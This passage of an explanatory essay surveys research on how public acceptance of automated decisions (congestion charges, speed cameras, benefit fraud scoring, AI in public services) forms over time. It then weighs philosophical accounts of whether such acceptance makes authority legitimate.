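| Value of own purchases | 14 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tax paid | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Share of the revenue | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cost of other people's purchases | −12 | −12 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | −8 | 4 | 0 |

A person who expected −8 and received 4 has a good reason to switch from "no" to "yes". This is learning, because the person has replaced a false prediction with an accurate one. Habituation would have changed the vote without correcting the prediction.

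The last column suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. A tax of 15 stops everyone from buying anything and leaves them worse off than no tax. After a trial of that tax, opposition should strengthen if people learn from results, but weaken if they merely get used to whatever is in place. Testing only good policies cannot separate the explanations, because both predict rising support.

Learning is much easier in a laboratory, where participants can see their earnings after each round. Stockholm's residents had no such feedback, and they did not keep believing that the charge reduced congestion, although it continued to do so. Someone whose benefit claim goes through a fraud-scoring system learns the outcome of that claim but almost nothing about how often the system is wrong. A trial of such a system would correct mistaken expectations only if its operators published the error rates.

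### What has failed to replicate

System justification has the weakest record of the four accounts. One of its most surprising predictions is that disadvantaged people will defend the system more than privileged people do, because they have more discomfort to reduce. Mark Brandt tested this in 2013 with surveys from the United States and many other countries. On average, the effect was close to zero or ran in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

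Recent experiments also cast doubt on the idea that threats make people defend the system. According to FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, two preregistered Japanese experiments published in 2026 did not find the effects that an influential 2005 study had reported. In two other studies, Kakimoto (2025) found that such a threat did not change how people judged the poor. All four null results concern Japan or judgements of poverty, so they do not rule out the effect everywhere, but they give little reason to expect a benefits scandal to make claimants defend the agency.

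In a 2010 experiment with 41 students, people who strongly defended the existing system became more willing to act for the environment after reading that doing so would preserve the American way of life. A replication by Kim and colleagues, with 567 participants, found no such effect on intentions but did find one on whether people signed petitions. This research is therefore weak evidence that officials can win acceptance for a new system by presenting it as a continuation of the old one.

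Part of the older evidence for rationalisation is also in doubt. Much of it comes from work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. In a standard experiment, people act against their beliefs and researchers check whether their attitudes change. When 39 laboratories repeated this experiment with nearly 4,900 participants, they found possible deficiencies in the method, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Laurin's field studies did not use that method, so they have to be judged on their own data. Of these, the smoking study is the one most worth repeating with a larger sample.

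### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can separate these explanations only if they survey people several times close to the launch date, rather than just once before it and once a year later. They also need to ask what people believe the system does, how often they encounter it and how much they value what it restricts. In Stockholm, where surveys included some of these questions, support rose even among residents without a car, who had no driving to rationalise giving up, which points towards status quo bias. More than one process can operate in the same city, so the signs in the table are most useful in combination.

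| Sign in the data | Learning | Status quo bias | Rationalisation | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When opinion changes | After people have seen results | Once the rule counts as the existing arrangement | Within days of the rule becoming certain or current | While people think the rule can still be stopped |
| Who changes most | Those whose expectations were most mistaken | Nearly everyone, including people the rule does not affect | Those it restricts who cannot avoid it | Those it restricts who value the freedom |
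| Beliefs about the rule's effects | Move towards the facts | Hardly change | Become more favourable, whatever the facts | Become less favourable, whatever the facts |
| Value of the lost freedom | Changes only if experience gives a reason | Hardly changes | Falls, and people recall using it less | Rises |
| Response to a rule that works badly | Support falls | Support mostly holds | Support holds until a way out appears | Resistance continues or grows |

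## Experiments on what makes automated decisions acceptable

Other researchers have run experiments on how people respond when software makes the decision. They varied who or what decides, how often the decisions are wrong and whether anyone can appeal. Most of the experiments measured opinion within minutes, but one followed American workers over several days.

### Working for an algorithm

In February 2023, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv began surveying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They invited 2,375 workers to take part, and 1,502 completed the last of three surveys. Their paper is *The Politics of Using AI in Policy Implementation*, and King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026) summarises the results.

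In the first survey, workers said how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a person to decide matters such as parole, food stamps, visas and where police patrol. The researchers also offered them more work, either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3, which supposedly suited people who are good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later, the workers were told which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen them for it. In fact, the researchers had allocated the jobs at random, and both consisted of reading eight comments by experts and marking how positive or negative each one was. Some workers got mostly hopeful comments about AI, some got mostly worried ones, and the rest got comments about fashion. Four to seven days afterwards, the workers answered the policy questions again in a survey that appeared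 to come from a different employer.

Workers who thought an algorithm had judged them were less satisfied and put less effort into the job. "An algorithm doesn't know me personally", one complained. But their support for AI in public policy did not measurably change, whether they got the better job or the worse one. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 points on a standardised scale, and all could be due to chance.

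The comments had a clearer effect. Hopeful comments about AI raised support by about 0.044 points, and the difference was still there days later. On one question, whether AI should decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, hopeful comments raised the share in favour by 12 percentage points and worried comments lowered it by 8. Views on parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was lowest to begin with, hardly changed.

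Seven of the eight comments each person read about AI leaned the same way, and many were predictions, so King's College London is generous in describing them as objective information. The experiment shows that a one-sided selection of expert opinion can shift views for several days. This fits the Swiss survey, in which acceptance fell after months of news about AI, although nobody controlled what the respondents had read.

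### One exposure and many

The result for personal experience is weaker evidence than it appears. The largest estimate, 0.010, has a margin of error of about 0.015, so the true effect could be as high as 0.025, more than half the effect of the hopeful comments. If each encounter with an algorithm raised support by only 0.005 points and the gains added up, ten encounters would raise it by more than the comments did. Nothing in the experiment suggests the gains would add up, but a single short job can't rule it out.

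The encounter also differed from most encounters with automated authority. Two dollars were at stake, the employer was private, and the workers could leave. Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect such an experience with a question about parole, and that a better test would be to study people who have been granted or refused a visa, permit or benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out what a better test would have to measure. Their subject is professionals, such as doctors, who receive an algorithm's advice, but the reasoning also applies to people whom an algorithm judges. They divide the total effect of long exposure into two parts:

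total effect = immediate effect + effect of repetition

If a first encounter lowers acceptance by six points and a year of further encounters raises it by ten, the total effect is a gain of four points, but an experiment with one encounter would measure a loss of six. Wang and Baiocchi call the effect of the further encounters the habituation effect. Their term includes learning, so it covers more than people ceasing to object without new reasons. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated exposure.

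To measure both parts, they propose giving some people the algorithm throughout, never giving it to others, and starting or stopping it for the rest at staggered dates. A benefits agency could do something similar by introducing a fraud score in different offices at different times. Comparing claimants at an office that has just started using the score with those at an office that started a year earlier would separate the first reaction from later ones.

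### Seeing a machine make mistakes

The best-known experiments on experience with algorithms, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), examined why people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate formula. In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts made by themselves, a statistical model or both, alongside the true results. Others saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

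The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. If so, exposure could make a good system less acceptable, because every system eventually makes mistakes. Baseball's challenge format partly avoids this problem, because spectators mostly see the umpire's mistakes.

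These experiments used simple statistical models that participants had only minutes to get to know, so they are of historical interest and are not evidence about current AI. In later experiments on tasks such as forecasting world events, people showed the opposite preference and gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, tentatively reconcile the findings by suggesting that people do not necessarily start out distrusting algorithms more than humans, but discount an algorithm's advice much more heavily once they have seen it make a mistake.

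Repeated use does not always push people in one direction either. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes made people sceptical of an algorithm's later advice. They also model three ways professionals can change with use: relying on the algorithm too much, ignoring more and more of its alerts, or gradually learning when to believe it. Growing acceptance is a good sign only when it comes from learning when to believe the algorithm.

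### Letting people adjust the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up to their 2015 paper, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) with a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. The share of participants who chose to use the model was 51% when they could not change its predictions and 74% when they could change each one by up to 50 bicycles.

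The researchers also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of those who saw the charts, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others. Chance could easily explain this gap, and with 280 participants, the study was too small to detect a modest effect of transparency.

| What participants could do | Average error (bicycles) |
|---|---|
| Take or leave the model | 128 |
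| Change its predictions by up to 50 | 110 |
| Change its predictions freely | 100 |
| The model alone | About 80 |

Allowing adjustment reduced the average error mainly because more people then chose to use the model. But even participants who could adjust freely did worse on average than the model would have done alone. Similarly, when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, the combination performed worse on average than the better of the two working alone, though results varied by task. A feature can therefore increase acceptance while making decisions less accurate, although this doesn't mean that a person should never intervene.

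The forecasters in these experiments were using an algorithm themselves, unlike a claimant whose case is scored by one. An official who can change a fraud score may like the software more as a result, but the claimant benefits only if the official changes the score when it is wrong.

### Comparing features of a permit system

In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues used a conjoint experiment to find out what the public would want from AI in public services. This kind of experiment varies several features at random to measure the effect of each. In December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK saw pairs of systems for issuing work visas or residents' parking permits and chose the one they preferred. Every system used AI to some degree.

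Half the respondents considered parking permits that officials issue by location, with little discretion, and the other half considered permits that officials issue by need and caring responsibilities, with a lot of discretion. The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised or lowered a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features.

| Feature | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
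|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions correct, instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application, instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| A person makes 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy, cost and appeals mattered most. Acceptance of a visa system was five points lower when a private developer built it rather than the government, and acceptance of a parking system was seven or eight points higher with a promise not to share personal data. Having a person make most of the decision had a clear effect only for visas, and that effect was small.

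Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's bad features. They tested 66 combinations, such as a system that allows no appeal but has a person make half the decision. About three results should fall below the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone, and only one did. In that result, more human involvement made people more willing to accept expensive parking permits. The tests therefore provide little evidence that a human can compensate for inaccuracy or the lack of an appeal, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a partial effect.

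The wording may partly explain the weak result for human involvement. Respondents read that an administrator "processes the application" even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so no system sounded fully automatic. A 75% to 25% split is also hard to picture, because the person might check the documents, hear the applicant's case or press a button, and people may feel differently about each.

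Respondents also had to pick one of the two systems, so someone who objected to both would still have shown a preference for the more accurate one. The experiment therefore shows which AI system people prefer, but not how many would accept one. In the broader survey by Sidhu and colleagues, about 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries considered eight reasons for governments to use algorithms, and 55.6% supported a majority of them. These respondents were judging stated reasons, such as making better use of public money, and a real system may not achieve those aims.

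### More trust and less control

People can approve of what AI does for them and still feel that they are losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* with 1,201 people in the UK, three of whom they excluded from the analysis for inattention. Each person read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail, and saw one of five versions of each. In one version, people did the work. In another, AI did routine work with clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits along with one problem each: the government could come to depend on the AI, nobody might be able to challenge its decisions effectively, or its workings were opaque.

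When respondents read only about the benefits of AI, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description also included any of the three problems, trust fell below its level under human officials, and the sense of losing control reached between 5.36 and 5.43. The share of respondents who felt a lack of control was 45.4% when humans did the work and 81.6% when the government depended on AI.

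People who read about AI's benefits were less likely to want the state to use more AI (23%) than people who read about human officials (45%). Wuttke and colleagues take this to mean that the system described had largely met the demand for AI. The growing sense of lost control may also have put some people off. When the description included a problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI.

Part of the rise in trust is close to automatic, because respondents had just read about an efficient system and one of the two questions asked whether government makes "quick and good decisions". The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AI, because no version of the text mentioned that human officials can be opaque too and that their decisions can be hard to challenge. A fairer test would describe both a slow, inconsistent benefits office and an opaque algorithm.

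Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure through success", in which people first trust AI because it is efficient and then lose that trust as they learn about the risks. If they are right, acceptance could rise at first and fall later, the opposite of what happened in Stockholm. But they measured each reaction only once, right after showing respondents a text for at least 30 seconds, so they did not observe anyone gaining trust and then losing it. People who read about a risk in a survey may also worry less about it after using the system for a year without trouble.

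### A message about speeding

Information can also raise support for automated enforcement. In *Seeing Speed Clearly*, Ralph asked 754 Americans to rate the danger of several kinds of driving from 0 to 10. The median rating was 10 for drunk driving, 9 for texting while driving and only 5 for driving at least 10 miles per hour over the limit on a main road. Half the respondents then read a short safety message about speed cameras, and the other half read a control message. All of them then said whether they would vote to approve cameras in their community.

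The safety message raised support among people who had rated speeding as less dangerous than drunk driving or texting. It had no significant effect on those who already considered speeding equally dangerous. This would be expected if the message worked by correcting a belief, since the second group had nothing to correct. But only 9% of respondents rated speeding on main roads as equally dangerous, or about 35 people per message, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in that group.

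Respondents also answered right after reading the message, before hearing any opposing arguments. Houston's voters had months to hear claims that the cameras were meant to raise money before they voted. A fairer test of the message would give people both sides' arguments and ask again a few weeks later.

### Traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States

*AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 601 people's opinions of three kinds of traffic surveillance. About 200 of them came from each of three regions. In the conventional kind of surveillance, people watch the camera footage. In the second, AI analyses the footage and officers act on what it finds. The third adds face recognition and shows offenders' photos, names and ID details on roadside screens, as some Chinese cities have done with jaywalkers.

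| Average acceptance, from 1 to 7 | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch the footage | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analyses the footage | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI, with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Europeans and Americans were much less willing to accept AI surveillance than conventional surveillance, whereas Chinese respondents accepted both about equally. Respondents everywhere accepted public shaming least, though in China the margin was small.

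Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people may be more accepting because AI is already part of daily life in China, from payments to policing. They also suggest that the three regions may agree about ordinary cameras because people have lived with them for decades. Both ideas fit the view that exposure raises acceptance, but the researchers did not measure exposure. The regions also differ in their media, laws and how safe people feel criticising official surveillance, even in an anonymous survey. The samples may not represent any of the three populations, because the researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on.

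The descriptions also differed in what the systems did, not just in whether they used AI. In the conventional system, operators looked for accidents and called for help. The AI system also looked for people breaking the rules and identified them. Some Europeans and Americans may therefore have objected to catching offenders or identifying pedestrians, regardless of whether AI or people did it. An experiment could better isolate the effect of AI by having people and AI look for the same offences, with the same penalties.

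### Fair treatment by a machine

Someone might accept a fine from a police officer but resent the same fine from a camera. One explanation is procedural justice, the view that people judge an authority largely by how it treats them. The psychologist Tom Tyler developed it through studies of people's dealings with the police and courts. In this view, people want a chance to give their side (voice), polite and dignified treatment (respect), and decisions that follow the same rules for everyone (neutrality). Someone who gets all three may accept a decision that goes against them.

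The criminologist Helen Wells applied this idea to British speed cameras in *The Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop* (2008). Drivers who objected to the cameras compared them with a traffic officer, who could ask why they were speeding, take account of an empty road and let them off with a warning. A camera treats everyone alike and gives drivers no chance to explain. The driver may not remember the journey by the time a notice arrives in the post. Wells's research explains what such drivers find unfair but was not designed to measure how many drivers feel that way.

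People who doubt that police officers are neutral may expect an officer's discretion to work against them, which gives them a good reason to give up the chance to talk to one. Sidhu and colleagues describe an American experiment on red-light cameras in which Black respondents supported automated enforcement more than white respondents did, specifically after being prompted to think about the racial make-up of the local police.

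The permit experiment fits procedural justice, even though human involvement had only a weak effect. An appeal gives applicants a voice, and removing it lowered perceived fairness by six or seven points. Having a person make 75% of the decision in a back office raised perceived fairness by two points at most, but this arrangement gives applicants no voice. Applicants may therefore care more about being heard than about having a human involved in the decision.

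Yet people can feel heard without gaining any influence. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online participants that used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of issues such as the minimum wage. Some participants then explored a display of other people's views and life stories, with recordings of their voices, before learning the group's decision. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had explored the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust than those who had not.

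Understanding why other people disagree is a good reason to think better of a vote, but the display gave the losing side no new way to change the result. A benefits agency could use the same method, publishing moving accounts from claimants and officials while continuing to make the same mistakes.

### Protection or reassurance

Accuracy was one of the most popular features in the permit experiment, and it protects people from wrong decisions. But a single accuracy percentage can mislead. Suppose an agency uses software to check 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the software correctly classifies 99% of the fraudulent claims and 99% of the honest ones. It would flag 99 fraudulent claims and 99 honest ones, so half of the flagged claims would be honest.

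| | Flagged as fraud | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fraudulent claims | 99 | 1 |
| 9,900 honest claims | 99 | 9,801 |

The agency can truthfully say that its software is 99% accurate, even though half the people it flags are honest. A claimant needs to know how often a flag is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for people like them. Respondents in the permit experiment saw only the overall accuracy figure, which is probably all a government announcement would include.

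An appeal can correct some of these errors. If one in five of the 99 honest claimants appeals, and every appeal succeeds, about 79 still lose out. Those who don't appeal may not have understood the letter, or may not have had time to gather evidence. Robodebt notices, for example, were hard to dispute because people needed old payslips. A right of appeal protects far more people if payments continue during the appeal and the agency has to prove its case.

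Human review depends on what the reviewer can see and do, which is probably why police checks missed the fault in England's motorway cameras. Reviewers may also be biased. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no evidence that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. But in one experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare-benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the protection might weaken as memories of the scandal fade. An agency could check by slipping cases with known errors into reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

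Transparency seems to protect people more than its modest popularity suggests. Few applicants will ask how a permit algorithm works, and most could not assess the answer, but one lawyer or journalist who reads the method can find a fault that affects thousands of people. Anyone who had seen Robodebt's method could have worked out that it would produce false debts for people with irregular work.

Low cost was also popular. It protects people from high fees but not from wrong decisions, and a government may even achieve it by employing fewer people to hear appeals. In the permit experiment, respondents could choose a cheap system that allowed appeals, but they weren't told how long an appeal would take or who would decide it.

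Participants also did not learn how often appeals succeeded. The description "Appeal of decision is possible" would have applied equally to an agency that corrects nearly every mistake people bring to it and to one that rejects almost all appeals unread, and both would have gained the same nine to twelve points.

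## Whether public acceptance makes authority legitimate

Most Stockholm residents came to support the road charge, and their support made it easier to keep. Whether their support also gave the city a right to impose the charge is a philosophical question, and the answer depends partly on exactly what they had accepted.

### The case for acceptance

Max Weber argued that when people obey rulers without being forced to or gaining anything by it, they do so because they believe the ruler is entitled to obedience. That belief can rest on tradition, on a leader's exceptional personal qualities, or on the ruler's holding office under proper rules. A driver who pays a speeding fine without protest usually has the last kind of belief. The driver may think the limit is silly but still thinks public authorities have the right to set speed limits.

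Weber was describing authority, and a description alone cannot show that anyone ought to rule. A democrat can argue that public acceptance justifies authority, because no adult is born with a right to govern another and people disagree deeply about what good government requires. If a community's own judgement cannot settle which powers it lives under, someone else's must, and it is hard to say why theirs should count for more. On this view, a philosopher who calls a city's popular road charge illegitimate is claiming an authority that the city never granted.

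There is also the practical argument that an authority nobody accepts has to rely on force. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a law article, warns that compliance then depends on constant surveillance and threats. Even a powerful state needs some cooperation. France, for example, could not realistically guard every speed camera when protesters began wrecking them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws a similar lesson from social media. The platforms gave people new ways to speak and publish, but faced public anger and tighter regulation because users questioned why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

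Automation weakens the practical argument, though. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes car leases under which software disables the car after a missed payment, so the lender no longer depends on unreliable debt collection. An agency that can stop a benefit electronically needs hardly any cooperation from the claimant. As enforcement gets cheaper, rulers depend less on acceptance. The practical argument explains why rulers have usually wanted to be accepted, but not why acceptance would entitle them to rule.

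### Believing in a power and being able to justify it

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham argued that the legitimacy of a power depends on whether people's beliefs can justify it, not on whether they believe it is legitimate.

The English motorway cameras that sometimes enforced an out-of-date speed limit illustrate the difference. Presumably nearly everyone in England thinks police should penalise drivers only for breaking the limit in force at the time. If legitimacy means being believed legitimate, these cameras' penalties were legitimate until the fault became public. On Beetham's account, the penalties were never legitimate, whether or not the public knew of the fault, because they broke a standard that drivers and police shared.

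Beetham set three tests for legitimate power: it must follow established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and subjects must justify those rules, and subjects must show their consent through actions such as voting. Robodebt failed the first test because its method was unlawful, and it would have failed even if every claimant had approved of it. Abiri cites Beetham when defining legitimacy as widespread belief, but this definition loses Beetham's distinction between legitimacy and belief in legitimacy.

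But Beetham's account still takes people's beliefs as the standard. The Dutch fraud model used citizenship as a factor when it scored parents. If everyone in the country, including the foreign parents, had believed that foreigners were more likely to cheat, the model might have passed his second test. Anyone who would still object to the model needs a standard that does not depend on the beliefs of the people involved.

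### Who is entitled to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt look for such a standard, and they argue that writers on automated decisions keep replacing it with something else, such as public acceptance. But public acceptance can rest on a mistake. People regarded Volkswagen as respectable until they learned that it had cheated on emissions tests. Mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because software looks objective and companies often keep its workings secret.

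Other writers judge legitimacy by fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise. *The Automated Administrative State*, an article by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, bases the legitimacy of American agencies on faith in their expertise, and warns that automation puts this at risk. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between what a power is for, how its holders use it, and who is entitled to hold it. A company might use a fraud model accurately, fairly and for a good purpose even though nobody had authorised the company to judge claimants.

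Their example is a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. Even if you have an excellent record as an investor, care about your friend, and would manage the money better, you aren't entitled to take over your friend's bank account.

Good results can still justify letting an illegitimate power act. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that South Africa's apartheid government was justified in enforcing the law against murder, even though it had no right to rule and the objection to its being in charge remained. They then examine whether consent, public reason or democratic authorisation might answer such an objection.

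### What a driver or a claimant could refuse

Consent is the closest of the three to acceptance. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can be subject to political power without their own consent. Because few people ever give it expressly, Locke added tacit consent. People give this by enjoying any part of a government's territory, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway", which implies that drivers agree to obey the speed limit by using the road.

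David Hume argued in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country can count as consent to its government only if a person could realistically leave. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no such choice. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Remaining on board does not mean that the man consents to the captain's rule.

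Stone and Mittelstadt also require consent to be informed and to leave people reasonable alternatives. A driver who avoids a speeding fine by keeping to the limit is still obeying the system. To refuse the camera, the driver would have to take another road or stop driving. After Stockholm extended its charge to the Essinge bypass, the practical way to refuse was to stop making the trip by car. A commuter near a train station could do that fairly easily, but a plumber with a van full of tools could not.

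A benefit claimant is closer to Hume's passenger. Only one agency pays the benefit, so a claimant who refuses its software loses the money they need for rent. Many claimants do not know that software has scored them, so they cannot have consented to it. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be voluntary. They conclude that consent can, at best, legitimate only low-stakes systems. Utah's pilot for acne patients probably meets that standard, because the patients know an AI is involved, agree to it, and can see a doctor instead.

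Survey answers are weaker than any of these forms of consent. A large majority in Northern Ireland support speed cameras, but they cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, and they did not knowingly grant anyone a power by answering a questionnaire.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town whose residents decide to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger claiming to be a constable orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey, because you cannot find out whether the claim is true. The residents wanted litter constables but failed to give any constable authority. He concludes that people must authorise a power publicly, know what they are authorising, and be able to withdraw the authorisation.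 Favourable public opinion does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

### Public reason and democratic authorisation

In the philosopher John Rawls's account of public reason, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essential parts no reasonable citizen would reject. Citizens should defend those parts with reasons others can share, rather than with their own religion or philosophy. His account would rule out a benefits system that denied hearings to members of one faith.

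Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reason cannot settle detailed questions. Suppose a fraud model screens 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them fraudulent. A low cut-off stops 40 fraudulent claims and 60 honest ones, while a high cut-off stops 25 fraudulent claims and 10 honest ones. The low cut-off catches 15 more frauds but stops payments to 50 more honest people. Reasonable citizens can disagree about whether that is worth it because they weigh unpaid rent and lost public money differently. The shared principles of a constitution do not determine which cut-off to choose.

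The two authors are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. In their view, power is objectionable because it lets some people decide for others. Democracy addresses this by giving everyone equal influence over who decides and within what limits, though it does not guarantee better or fairer decisions.

Stone and Mittelstadt propose using existing legislatures and regulators to oversee automated decisions, which they compare to insurance. Lawmakers decide who may sell insurance, how much capital a seller needs and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and insurers then set the premiums. Lawmakers could likewise decide who may run an automated decision system and under what constraints, and leave the technical choices to experts. Wealth and education give some citizens more influence than others, so no real democracy fully meets the democratic ideal. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore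 treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

This proposal's weak point is the boundary between constraints and technical choices. Setting a fraud cut-off looks technical, but it involves deciding how much bias and risk to accept, which the proposal lists among the questions that divide reasonable people. If experts settle those questions, they hold much of the power that voters were supposed to authorise. A legislature could reduce the problem by voting openly on the maximum share of honest claimants whose payments the agency may stop.

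In this account, acceptance matters mainly when people express it through a recognised procedure. Stockholm's referendum gave the city's congestion charge a mandate that an opinion poll could not have given it. Someone who values democratic authorisation can criticise Gothenburg's elected council for keeping its charge after voters rejected it in an advisory referendum, and still think the council had the right to decide.

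### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate without anyone having voted for it. He was concerned with practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) contrasts this with theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe. A fraud score that gives an official the likelihood that a claim is false has at most theoretical authority. If the official has to stop the payment whenever the score is high, the score also has practical authority.

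On Raz's service conception, an authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. His main test, the normal justification thesis, is whether someone would act better on those reasons by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) also requires that deciding the matter for yourself is not more important than deciding it correctly. Choosing whom to marry plausibly fails this requirement.

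Every driver has a strong reason not to kill anyone. The engineers who recommend a speed limit may know about past crashes and hidden driveways, while the driver sees only a clear road. Most drivers will probably act more safely by keeping to a sensible limit than by judging each bend for themselves, so the limit has authority over them even if they resent it. The camera only detects people who ignored the limit, so it can have no more authority than the limit does. If the limit is far too low for the road, even a perfectly accurate and popular camera would not give it authority.

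The test is harder to apply to an AI that exercises discretion, because the result depends on whose judgement the AI replaces. In Utah, one of the safety targets for Nolla's AI is 95% agreement with physicians. A patient choosing an acne drug alone would presumably do much worse, so the patient has good reason to follow the AI. A physician does not, because agreement doesn't measure who was right in the other 5% of cases. Raz expected this kind of variation, and suggested in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety.

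Suppose an AI decides whether benefit claimants had a good excuse for missing a deadline. Whether a rash clears up can be observed, but nothing that happens later proves that an excuse was good. Agreement with past officials shows only that the AI decides as they did, including when they were wrong. The test also suits the official better than the claimant, because an official might decide better by following the AI, whereas a refusal doesn't guide the claimant in doing anything and only takes the money away.

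*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that people do not have to understand a Razian authority's reasoning, but they do have to be able to judge its record. If an AI became far more capable than the people under it, even judging its record could become impossible.

The main objection to Raz is that good results do not show who is entitled to decide. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best is therefore in charge. Raz can handle the friend with the bad investments, because he can say that people are entitled to mismanage their own money. Public decisions are harder for him. If an elected council and a private company would set equally good speed limits, his main test favours neither, yet most people would say that the council has a claim the company lacks. Scott Hershovitz argues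 in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception cannot explain where democratic authority comes from.

A defender of Raz could reply that two competing sets of limits would be dangerous, so drivers have reason to follow whichever body other drivers already follow. That is a fair answer, but it makes acceptance matter again, because a body that nobody follows cannot coordinate traffic, however good its limits are.

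### Ground, necessary condition or evidence

Acceptance could play three roles in making an authority legitimate. It could be the ground of legitimacy, meaning that acceptance itself entitles the authority to rule. This is the strongest claim and the hardest to defend. In Houston, most voters rejected the red-light cameras, but most drivers supported them in a poll a few months later. If majority acceptance were the ground, the cameras would have gone from illegitimate in the autumn to legitimate by the spring, although neither the cameras nor the reasons for them had changed. Counting only formal votes would avoid this result, but then the entitlement would come from a fair procedure that gives each voter an equal say, which is democratic authorisation.

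Acceptance is more plausibly a necessary condition for legitimacy. On this view, a power that most of its subjects consistently reject cannot be legitimate, however well it works. This would explain why a government should hesitate to impose even an excellent system on a hostile public. Acceptance would not be sufficient, since a popular system can still be unlawful. The condition also has to specify whose acceptance counts. If most drivers reject a camera outside a school, the pupils who cross the road there still have an interest in it, though they can neither drive nor vote.

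Acceptance can also be evidence that a system meets some other standard, such as treating people fairly or making few mistakes. People who live under a system notice things officials miss, including confusing letters and appeals that change nothing. But their acceptance is weaker evidence if people often come to accept bad systems too.

Suppose half of all new systems are well run and 80% of those win majority support within five years. The last column gives the chance that a system with majority support is well run.

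| Badly run systems that also win majority support | Chance that a supported system is well run |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
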